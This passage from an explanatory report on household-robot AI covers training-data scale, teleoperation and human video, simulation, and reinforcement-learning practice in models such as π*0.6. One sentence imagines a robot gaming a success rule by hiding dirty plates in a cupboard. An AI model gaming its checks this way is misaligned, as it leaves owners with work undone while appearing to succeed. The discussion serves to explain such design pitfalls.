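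To find out how much the number of homes mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of the data rather than its quantity. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves.

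This is among the best evidence that variety can overcome the differences between homes, but the model only had to cope with new rooms and objects, not new chores. All four chores (putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed) were in the training data.

The scoring was also generous. In the sink task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that lifted every dish and dropped it on the floor would score 50%. An owner would learn more from the full-task success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot met every part of the goal.

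Leaving out parts of the training data showed where the model's ability came from. The figures below, from *π0.5*, are for a test in which the robot had to pick one named object out of five and put it away. The new types of object included a funnel and safety goggles.

| Training data | Chose the right object, new types | Put it away, new types | Put it away, familiar types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94% | 94% | 83% |
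| Without web data | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Without laboratory recordings | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 33% | 31% | 57% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the new types of object went only into a drawer, while the familiar types went into a drawer or a sink. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time. Web data helped with unfamiliar kinds of object but made almost no difference with familiar ones, and its effect on the four full chores was too small to measure reliably. Web captions can help a network recognise an object such as a funnel, but they contain no movements, and recordings from other robots mattered more throughout.

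The smaller written tasks turned out to be useful mostly as training. A version that learned to write them but skipped this step when working came second only to the full model. The full model even did slightly better than a version in which a human expert chose each smaller task. (Whether a general language model could do the choosing is a separate question.)

The robots had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for them to open. A robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe. While putting things away, a robot might open and close the same drawer several times.

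### Models since π0.5

Physical Intelligence has since released several more models, including π*0.6 in November 2025, which also learns by reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through practice. With its successor, π0.7, released in April 2026, the company returned to the question of how to use recordings. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a 4-billion-parameter Google model with an action expert of 860 million parameters, nearly three times the size of π0's.

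Ordinary imitation learning copies clumsy demonstrations as faithfully as good ones, so developers usually discard failed attempts. π0.7's developers kept many failed attempts and attached descriptions of how well each attempt went. The network learns what both good and bad attempts look like, and the developers then prompt it for a good one. This may also reduce drift, because failed attempts contain situations that clean demonstrations leave out. Some training examples also include a picture of the intended result.

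Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model matched versions fine-tuned for single tasks. It also reports the first signs that a model can combine skills from different tasks, for example to use a new kitchen appliance. In one test, a robot folded laundry although the training data contained no laundry folding by that type of robot. Other robots had folded a lot of laundry for earlier models, so the model was probably applying a familiar skill to a new body. That would still be valuable, because a company could change its robot's arms without having to record every chore again.

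Other groups are changing how the network handles images. Most VLAs first compress each picture with a separate vision network, and the action expert works from the compressed version. Fan and colleagues built a model called NEO-VLA without that separate network, and let the action expert use information from both early and late stages of visual processing. The early stages, where details such as edges and positions are still easy to extract, proved especially useful. NEO-VLA did particularly well when the researchers added noise to its images or moved the camera, a change that often makes other models fail. Fan and colleagues caution that the models they compared also differed in size and earlier training, so the new design may not account for the whole gain.

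### What pretraining transfers

To test whether pretraining helps a robot learn new tasks, Black and colleagues trained π0 on several tasks with and without it. The pretrained version often did better, sometimes by a factor of two, and the gains were generally larger on tasks that resembled its earlier training. Pretraining helped most when there were few demonstrations. On a task that involved putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 clearly beat the other methods with one hour of demonstrations, but did about as well as they did with five.

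The same experiments showed that pretraining doesn't always help much. OpenVLA and Octo, two other models pretrained on a large public collection of robot data, did worse after fine-tuning than small policies trained only on the task at hand.

Most of these results come from only ten trials per task. If two policies both succeed 60% of the time, their scores over ten trials each will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time. With 50 trials each, they would differ that much about one time in 20.

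In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute published a much larger comparison, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Its researchers pretrained policies on almost 1,700 hours of robot data using diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real trials were in random order, and the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

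After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies performed better overall than single-task policies, and their advantage tended to be larger when conditions differed from training. They could learn new tasks with a third to a fifth of the demonstrations that a single-task policy needed. Performance also rose steadily with more pretraining data. Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained policies did not consistently beat the single-task ones. The researchers thought this was partly because the pretrained policies followed instructions poorly. They also found that the method used to rescale the numbers in the data could matter more than the design of the network.

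The Toyota study is stronger evidence than the π0 experiments because it was larger and used blind testing, and it supports a more modest conclusion than company demonstrations suggest. Pretraining makes new skills easier to teach and less fragile, but robots still have to be taught them. π0.7 may have reduced that need, since it performed some tasks without any demonstrations of them.

Even so, companies still fine-tune models for particular jobs. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers train its latest models on their own recordings. One of them, Almond, spent four days repeatedly training and testing a model on a single task, smoothing the rough edges of a part for its own robot. Four days is quick for a factory job, but a household has dozens of chores and no engineer to train the robot. Developers also have little way of knowing in advance how long a chore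 will take to teach. Black and colleagues could not say how much data, or what kind, a task needs before a robot does it almost perfectly.

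## Where can enough training data come from?

The companies that built the first large language models did not have to pay people to write, because the web was already full of text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion usable tokens (words or pieces of words), a thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Text also contains its own answers. When a model is trained to predict the next word of a recipe, the correct word is already on the page, so a single page provides hundreds of examples.

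A robot policy needs examples that pair what the robot sensed with the movement it made next. Nobody had much reason to record such pairs before there were robots to train. Millions of people have filmed themselves cooking, but their videos don't record joint angles or how hard the cook gripped the knife. Someone therefore has to produce the data on purpose and usually pay for every hour of it.

### The 100,000-year data gap

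Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (August 2025). He measures data by the time a person would need to read or view it, and estimates that a large model of text and images is trained on about 100,000 years' worth. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of held about one year's worth and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot model as ChatGPT has would take about 100,000 years.

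A calculation with typical figures gives a similar result. At three-quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens make about 11 trillion words. Reading them at 240 words a minute without stopping would take about 89,000 years. The 10,000 hours of robot recordings used to train π0 add up to 1.1 years. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says he thinks robots will need even more data than language models because physical work is more complex.

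One weakness of the estimate is that the result depends on the unit. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models, according to Scientific American. That comparison counts raw visual data, but the child is tens of thousands of years behind the models if data is measured in hours. Neither comparison can be used to estimate how much experience a robot needs before it can clear a table.

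The roboticist Chris Paxton objects to the assumed rate instead. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, he aims for 2 trillion tokens, the amount behind Meta's Llama 2 model. He counts only ten useful tokens a second, because successive camera images are nearly identical, and gets about 6,300 years for one robot that never stops. Allowing for wasted time, he raises this to 70,000 years. He then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, plus ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data:

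70,000 / 1,000 / 10 / 10 = 0.7 years

Dividing by ten twice assumes that simulation and video multiply each other's value, which Paxton admits may be false. If their contributions are added instead, each robot-year brings 21 years of data, and the answer is 3.3 years. That still fits his broader conclusion that a company could gather enough data in a few years for perhaps a billion dollars, provided that an hour of simulation or video is as useful as an hour of robot data.

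Data collection has sped up a great deal. Three months after Goldberg's editorial, the start-up Generalist AI announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. In November 2026, Nvidia released 100,000 hours of tracked human movement from an internal collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Robot recordings remain scarcer. The largest open set, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*.

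| Collection | Who does the tasks | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Robots | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | People | 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | People | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's target | | 877 million | 100,000 |

Nvidia's collection shrinks the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 900. But the two largest collections are recordings of people, so their value depends on how much a robot can learn from human movement.

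### Teleoperated robots

Teleoperation produces the data that best matches the robot, because every recorded movement is one the robot can make. But it is slow, since an operator working for eight hours records at most eight hours of data. A workstation costs $40,000 to $60,000, according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

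Suppose a company ran 1,000 robots for 8 hours a day, 300 days a year. They would record 2.4 million hours of data a year, or 274 years' worth. The fleet would match Generalist AI's half a million hours in two and a half months, but would need 365 years to reach Goldberg's target. If each robot cost $50,000 and each operator a hypothetical $20 an hour, the first year would cost $98 million, or about $41 per recorded hour, not counting rent, repairs and computing.

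Real centres seem to produce much less. A training base in Beijing has more than 150 robots, which at the same pace would record 360,000 hours a year. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours in total by September 2026. Much of what a fleet records may also be repetitive. *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Fernando Flores, a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

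### Hand-held grippers and gloves

People can also record a task without a robot by doing it with a copy of the robot's hand. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a 2024 research device, is a handheld gripper with a camera attached. Software works out the gripper's path from the images, and a robot with the same gripper can then try to follow a similar one. Cheng Chi, who led UMI's development, later co-founded Sunday, a home-robot company that uses a sensor glove shaped to match its robot's hand. A related wearable rig costs about $600 in parts. At that price, getting into enough different homes becomes a bigger problem than buying equipment.

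Researchers at Tsinghua University used UMI for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), and about a tenth of their recordings were unusable. UMI's tracking software can lose track of the gripper's position in dark rooms or near blank walls. When the gripper pulls a drawer, the drawer can fill the camera's view and make the software register the gripper as stationary, so the researchers avoided tasks with drawers. UMI also records only the gripper's path, and a robot's arm may not be able to reach the same spots.

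Generalist AI has taken wearable devices furthest. According to *GEN-1*, the company pretrained its April 2026 model on human recordings alone, then used about an hour of robot data for each task. The model averaged a 99% success rate at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% without pretraining. These are the company's own tests on repetitive tasks, and it acknowledges that other tasks fell short of 99%. The system also learned from practice and used better training methods, so the extra data does not explain all of the improvement. A later model, GEN-1.5, attempts a task after a single demonstration, but IoT Tech News (2026) describes its success rates as modest and its tasks as short and simple.

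### First-person video

A camera on someone's head can record while they do their ordinary work. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. (Recording inside homes raises privacy problems of its own.)

Preparing footage for training costs more than filming it. An industry expert estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan ($14) to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At those rates, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan. Footage made to one customer's requirements is also hard to sell to another.

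Goldberg estimates that YouTube already has about 35,000 years of video, but he considers it too hard to recover precise 3D finger movements from flat images. Tracking hands during filming removes part of that difficulty. The recordings still don't measure forces, and human hands can do things a gripper cannot.

Even so, human video can help a great deal. For *EgoScale* (2026), researchers at Nvidia pretrained a model on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video with estimated hand positions. They then added about 50 hours of recordings of people wearing gloves and cameras, with the cameras positioned as they are on the robot, and about four hours of robot data. Task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The robot's hand had 22 degrees of freedom and moved much like a human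 one. Results also improved with a three-fingered hand, but it is unclear from the survey whether the method works as well for hands very unlike a person's.

More video does not always help. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added video labelled with hand movements. Success on three real tasks rose from 55% with no video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% with 5,000. When the labels were instead generated by a network from changes in the picture, success kept rising and reached 85%. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point drop. *UniWAM* (2026) found that human data hurt performance when there was little of it and helped only at larger scale. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), by contrast, success rose at every step up to 7,831 hours. How developers label the video and mix it with robot data seems to matter as much as the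 number of hours.

### Why simulation suits walking better than cloth

A simulated robot costs almost nothing to copy and can practise much faster than a real one. Nearly every company that makes humanoids now uses simulation to teach them to walk, according to Understanding AI. The robotics company Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator, and the policy could still control a real four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

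The drawback of simulation is that its physics differs from the real world's, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail with an awkward grip that would probably have failed on a real hammer, partly because the simulator modeled friction imperfectly.

Developers usually respond by varying the simulation at random. If a policy has trained on thousands of simulated terrains, from slippery to rough, a real floor will probably resemble one of them. This approach suits walking because most of what moves is the robot itself, which its makers can measure, and the ground mostly stays still. If a foot lands slightly off, the next step can also often correct it.

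A shirt has far more unknowns. Its movement depends on how the fabric bends, stretches and rubs against itself, and a small error in simulating these can change which fold forms. Random variation helps only if some version of the simulation behaves like the real object. If simulated cotton never clings when damp, a policy can practise on a million simulated shirts without learning to peel two damp layers apart. The same problem arises with a tomato that splits under the knife. Variation can also teach a policy the wrong compromise, since a grip firm enough for every wet glass in the simulator would crush a paper cup.

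To test how much variety in simulated training data can help, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) generated 5,704 hours of recordings in 94,200 simulated environments, an average of less than four minutes in each. A policy trained on these recordings worked on a real robot for several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt cloth, rope, food or tight insertions, which they described as an open challenge. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, is betting that enough variety will overcome the gap between simulation and reality, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

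### More homes or more repeats?

The Tsinghua study is the clearest test of what kind of data to collect. Its researchers recorded people pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 places with a different set of objects in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these pairs of place and objects, and tested them in eight new places with new objects. The results roughly followed a power law:

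1 − S = βnᵅ

Here S is the score, with a maximum of 1, and n is the number of pairs. β and α are constants fitted to the results, and α is negative, so the shortfall 1 − S shrinks as n grows. For the mouse task, the fit predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 pairs. The policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, which implies an α of about −0.5. Quadrupling the number of pairs would roughly halve the shortfall.

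Recording more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. With this approach, four people recorded enough demonstrations in one afternoon to teach a robot two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Full-task success rates across the four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5%. The tasks were simple, though, and the robot never poured any water because the bottle's cap stayed on.

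The forecast of 1,191 pairs is uncertain because it is 37 times the largest number tested and comes from a curve fitted to only six points. With so few points, the researchers left out a term for errors that more data cannot remove. If such errors exist, this method may never reach a score of 0.99.

*GE-Act 2.0*, a September 2026 paper from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reported a much broader test, with 100 short tasks in new scenes and no extra training for any of them.

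| Hours in the final training stage | Success on AgiBot's main robot |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

All four versions started from the same pretrained parts, so even the one trained on the least data had benefited from far more than 300 hours. Using a hundred times more data in the last stage raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, but the robot still failed more than half the time.

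Success rates varied widely between skills. The robot succeeded at 76.7% of wiping attempts, a skill with 824 hours of data, but only 3.3% of sweeping attempts, which had 65 hours. It never succeeded at zipping, which had 16 hours. Across skills, ten times as much data was associated with about seven times the odds of success, equivalent to going from a 10% success rate to 44%. Some skills are also harder than others, so this comparison does not prove that more data would make the robot better at sweeping. But it suggests that a household robot needs recordings of rare chores as well as more hours of common ones.

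Precise tasks may need far more data. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole with varying clearance. For a 70% success rate, their fitted curve implies about 700 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimetres, 9,300 at five and 100,000 at four. The number becomes infinite at 2.35 millimetres, though better equipment, such as a camera on the wrist, moves that limit. By this curve, folding towels, which tolerates errors of a centimetre or more, should take relatively few demonstrations, while inserting keys and plugs should take many.

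Companies often report a different measure, the error in predicting the next movement. Generalist AI fits it with

L(D) = (D_c/D)ᵅ

where L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants for each group of tasks (α is positive here). Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion continued. But a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a finished chore. The Tsinghua team found that the two often failed to match, whereas *EgoScale* found that prediction error was a good guide to success on real robots. A meta-analysis of 327 papers found that performance generally improves with more data, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), which adds that controlled studies remain rare.

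### Who pays for robots that are not yet useful?

A robot that did paid work could record data at little extra cost. But a robot needs data before it can do useful work, which Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, calls a chicken-and-egg problem. For now, investors pay for most of the data collection. A company can also sell unfinished robots to early customers, who pay for part of the training and let the robots collect data in a variety of homes.

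Goldberg proposes building useful robots first, then collecting training data as they work. Engineers would combine learned components with older, modular methods based on geometry and physics to make a robot reliable enough at one job for customers to buy. The data it recorded would help it do that job better and learn a similar one, gradually widening its range of skills.

His main examples are Waymo, whose cars collect data as they carry passengers, and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and staff step in to help. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages for paying customers and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi has also used to develop machines that stack packages. But 22 years is less than half of what Generalist AI had collected from people by April 2026, and all of Ambi's data concerns packages.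 If variety matters as much as the Tsinghua results suggest, sorting another 100 million packages would do little to help a robot hang up a coat.

Goldberg expects systems trained mainly on data to eventually overtake traditional engineering, but he disagrees with their supporters about how soon. Other roboticists are also divided. At a debate in May 2025, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that data is critical for robots to work reliably in unpredictable places, with models providing structure, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL replied that real-world robot data is scarce and that adding more without underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Tedrake considers it unsettled whether data or models will take the lead.

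The hard part of applying Goldberg's plan to homes is choosing the first job. Robot vacuums already do useful work in millions of homes, but they never pick anything up, so their recordings contain no grasps. Commercial laundries may be a better place to start. DYNA's robots fold towels there for paying clients, and households at least need towels folded too.

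## Can robots improve by practising and by predicting the results of their actions?

A robot that folds towels in a commercial laundry can make hundreds of attempts a day, and its cameras record the result of each one. Imitation learning makes poor use of these recordings because it trains a robot to copy examples, and an attempt where the robot fumbled a corner is a bad example. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a score for how well each attempt went, so the robot can also learn from failed attempts what to avoid.

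### What copying leaves out

People tend to work slowly when they teleoperate a robot, because they often can't feel what the grippers touch. A policy trained on their demonstrations learns the slow pace along with the skill, so if an operator takes three minutes to fold a shirt, a policy that copies the operator perfectly will also take three minutes.

Copying also gives every movement equal weight. A two-millimetre error adds the same amount to the loss whether the gripper is crossing empty space or closing on a collar, but only the error at the collar is likely to spoil the fold. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π*0.6* that a policy trained this way can at best match its demonstrations. Operators can take over and record a correction when the robot goes wrong, but this mainly fixes large mistakes. It does little for speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and even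 experts correct it inconsistently.

### Value and advantage

A single score for a whole attempt doesn't show which of several thousand movements mattered. If a robot drops a shirt after two minutes, the cause may be a bad grip ten seconds earlier, and everything before that grip may have been excellent. Many reinforcement learning methods therefore estimate, at every moment, how well the attempt is going.

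Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 loses one point for every step it takes, plus a large penalty if the attempt fails. The value of a situation is the total score the robot can expect from there to the end, on average, if it carries on as usual. When success is certain, the value is just minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value predicted:

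A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here r is the score at each step, V is the value, o is what the robot observes, and N is the number of steps between the two estimates. Suppose a robot that takes 50 steps a second is folding a shirt, and the value is −1,000, meaning about 20 seconds of work remain. If the value is −900 one second later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot did two seconds' worth of work in one. If the shirt slips instead and the value falls to −1,300, the advantage is −50 − 1,300 + 1,000 = −350, so the robot lost seven seconds.

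### How π*0.6 practises

Amin and colleagues took a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on one task. They then repeated a three-stage loop.

First, the robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an operator steps in to correct mistakes. Second, a computer trains a separate network to estimate the value. The correct values for training come from recordings of the attempts, which show how many steps remained after each image and whether the attempt succeeded.

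Third, the computer trains the policy on all the recordings, good and bad. Each action is labelled "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the operator's corrections are good. When the robot later works on its own, the software always gives the policy the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of movement that went well during practice.

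Better-known methods directly raise the probability of actions that scored well, but that probability is hard to calculate for policies that use flow matching to turn random noise into movements. Amin and colleagues tried two established methods on the same laundry data, and both struggled to improve on the model as it was before practice.

The tests used two fixed arms with simple grippers. The table compares the final model with the same model before it practised.

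| Task | Time limit | Successes per hour | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Up 50% | Over 90% |
| Folding a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Assembling and labelling a box | 600 seconds | About doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

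Practice also roughly halved the failure rate on the shirt and espresso tasks, but most of the improvement in output must have come from speed. If the success rate for espresso rose from 80% to 90%, for example, that alone would increase the number of drinks per hour by only an eighth. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

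Practice could also fix a known fault. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The test used a single T-shirt that always started in the same position, so it doesn't show that the fix carries over to other clothes.

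Other developers have since used similar ideas. Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, learned from failed attempts labelled by quality. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the winning method in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the contest in simulated housework, as a form of "RSI", or recursive self-improvement. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, tested on 12 simulated chores. The researchers added 2,400 of the robot's own successful runs to its human demonstrations, and full-task success rose from 46.7% to 50.3%.

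### What practice would need in a home

Practice is easy to organise in a simulator. The software tracks the position of every object, so it can score an attempt and instantly reset the scene. In a home, a person or the robot has to do both.

Judging whether an attempt succeeded can be hard. Amin and colleagues had people rate several aspects of each attempt. A robot could check its own camera images instead, but a careless rule would reward the wrong behaviour. If the rule for tidying a kitchen were that no dishes remain on the counter, a robot could satisfy it by putting dirty plates in the cupboard.

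The robot also needs something to practise on. It can shake out a shirt and fold it again, but it needs a new egg each time it practises cooking one. People reset the scenes for π*0.6, and its developers name this reliance on human effort as a limitation. If a robot instead waited for chores to come up naturally, a household that runs its dishwasher once a day would take about 20 months to provide 600 loads, whereas 1,000 such households would provide them in less than a day. Pooling practice from many homes therefore looks much more realistic than having each robot learn alone.

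Practice can also cause damage. In simulated chores, Liang and colleagues saw robots tip over a cart, knock a lamp into a gap between furniture and scatter chopped food into a sink, without fixing any of it. A robot that breaks a glass once in 100 attempts would break about six in 600 practice attempts. A family would probably stop the practice before then, although a company can accept the loss.

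π*0.6 avoids some of this risk because it tries little that is new. It finds different ways of doing a task through random variation in its own movements and through human corrections. That makes its practice safer than trying movements at random, but it also makes the robot unlikely to discover a much better technique. For now, a company's test kitchen seems a better place to practise than a customer's.

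### Predicting images and movements together

A robot might need less practice if it could already predict how objects move. Most VLAs start from networks trained on still images and text, which show a towel but not how it falls. Video-generating networks are trained on huge numbers of clips of things falling, sliding and folding. A world action model starts from one of these video networks and predicts future images and robot movements together.

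Many of these models imagine a future first and then work out how to reach it. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write this as

p(a | o, ℓ) = ∫ p(v | o, ℓ) p(a | o, ℓ, v) dv

Here o is the current camera view, ℓ is the instruction, v is a possible future video and a is an action chunk. The first term inside the integral is the probability of a particular future video, and the second is the probability of the movements given that video. In practice the model usually generates one video instead of adding up all the possible ones. If the video shows the gripper holding a mug by its handle, the model only has to find the movements that produce that grip.

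This differs from testing a plan in advance. A model trained on successful demonstrations tends to predict that the task will go well, so it may give no warning that a glass is about to break.

### Inside the Cosmos 3 entry

He and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Intellifusion, used a world action model to take second place in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, with a full-task success rate of 41.2%. They fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which can generate both video and actions, on 200 demonstrations of each of the challenge's 100 chores.

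The model receives the instruction, the robot's joint positions, and the current views from the robot's head and wrist cameras, along with those from one and two seconds earlier. Comparing the views can show whether a door is opening or closing, which a single image can't.

Two smaller networks track progress. One estimates which stage the chore has reached, and the other identifies the current skill, such as picking up or opening. The team created the stages by cutting each demonstration into five to 15 equal slices of time, following Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 method. On 24 chores where skills and stages matched closely, He and colleagues found that inferring the stage from the current skill, rather than estimating it separately, raised success from 52.5% to 56.3%.

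The model then generates the next images and movements. It starts with random noise for both and removes the noise from them together in four rounds, so each can influence the other. For example, it might generate an image of an open fridge alongside the movements that pull its handle. The result is an action chunk covering about two seconds.

The system generates five of these chunks at once. For some chores it averages the arm movements and takes a majority vote on whether to open or close the gripper. Averaging can cause a collision when some chunks pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. The system reduces this risk by steering all five towards the end of the previous chunk. Instead of averaging, it can also pick the chunk most similar to the other four.

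Next, the robot carries out the movements faster than the demonstrators did, typically by 30%, executing 26 commands in the time normally taken by 20. This is a cruder way to compensate for slow demonstrations than reinforcement learning, but the robot doesn't need to practise.

Finally, the system swaps in adapters, small sets of extra parameters that specialise the large network without retraining all of it. Four adapters cover picking, placing, opening and closing, and the skill estimate determines when to use them. Another 17 cover groups of chores. Seventeen chores begin in the same kitchen and look alike at the start, so the team put each in a different group to prevent mix-ups. These group adapters raised full-task success from 21.3% to 26.9%. Choosing the best settings for each chore and adding the skill adapters raised it to 38.1% in the team's own tests.

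Some of this would be hard to transfer to a home. The system needs to know which of the 100 chores it is doing, and nobody can prepare an adapter for a chore that hasn't come up yet. The skill adapters are more promising, because a skill like opening a drawer is useful in many chores. He and colleagues also didn't test a VLA with the same additions, so it's unclear from their result how much the video prediction helped.

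### Does a robot need to imagine the future while it works?

Yuan and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company Galaxea AI, tested more directly whether world action models benefit from predicting video while the robot works, or only from having learned to predict it during training. They built four versions of a model on the same video network. In one, called Fast-WAM, the network learns to predict video during training, but the part that produces movements never has access to the predicted images. The developers can therefore switch off video prediction when the robot is working without affecting its movements.

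The table gives success rates on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Version | Trained to predict video | Generates video while working | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Images and movements together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Images first, then movements | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

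Scores on RoboTwin fell by eight percentage points without video training, but did not fall when the model skipped generating images of the future. On LIBERO, generating those images helped slightly, but video training helped more. The project page for *Fast-WAM* also reports a test in which a real robot folded towels. Fast-WAM chose its movements in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 when the model generated images first. Without video training, the robot succeeded much less often and took longer.

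However, these tests were close to the training conditions. Even RoboTwin's randomly varied scenes resembled most of the training data, which included 25,000 demonstrations with the same kind of variation. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on tasks absent from training, using models trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings. On three real tasks, the Fast-WAM design succeeded in 13.3% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for a model that first generated a prediction of the future.

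One task was to put three blocks in a bowl. The Fast-WAM design placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never all three, while the other model placed all three in 85%. Each model made only 60 attempts across the three tasks, but the gap is too large to be luck. But on familiar LIBERO tasks, the two designs were within about one point of each other.

So Fast-WAM's finding seems to hold mainly in familiar conditions. Training on video prediction provides most of the benefit there, but a household robot regularly faces new situations, where predicting a particular future can make a large difference.

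Kapoor and colleagues propose a way to keep most of that benefit with less computation. A video generator normally turns noise into an image over many small steps, and each starting pattern of noise leads to one particular future. Their model, iWAM, learns to cover many of these steps at once. It runs the video network once and passes the unfinished result to the part that produces movements. In simulation, its success rate was close to that of full image generation, with about a sixth of the delay.

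Long tasks remain difficult for world action models. In *Mobile WAM*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested one on a real robot with a moving base, and it beat π0.5 on all five household tasks. But on the longest task, which involved opening something, fetching an object, depositing it and closing what had been opened, it succeeded only 15% of the time, while π0.5 never succeeded. About a fifth of the failures they analysed happened because the robot didn't recover from an initial mistake.

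### Correcting a failed attempt

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, described A²-MEAS, a system designed to recover from such mistakes. It combines a policy, A²-WLA, with a way to correct it. The policy uses six images covering about eight and a half seconds. It also predicts a compressed description, rather than a picture, of the scene 50 steps later.

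When something goes wrong, the robot pauses and a general-purpose AI model reviews the recent images and movements. Other software can locate and track the objects involved. The model then writes an instruction, such as lifting a coffee filter and lining it up with the cup. An adapter uses this instruction, the objects' positions and the failed movements to adjust the policy's next planned movement.

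The researchers first tested the policy on real robots with the correction system turned off. In 20 attempts at each of 12 tabletop tasks, it succeeded 57.92% of the time, compared with 26.67% for π0.5. The gains varied a lot by task.

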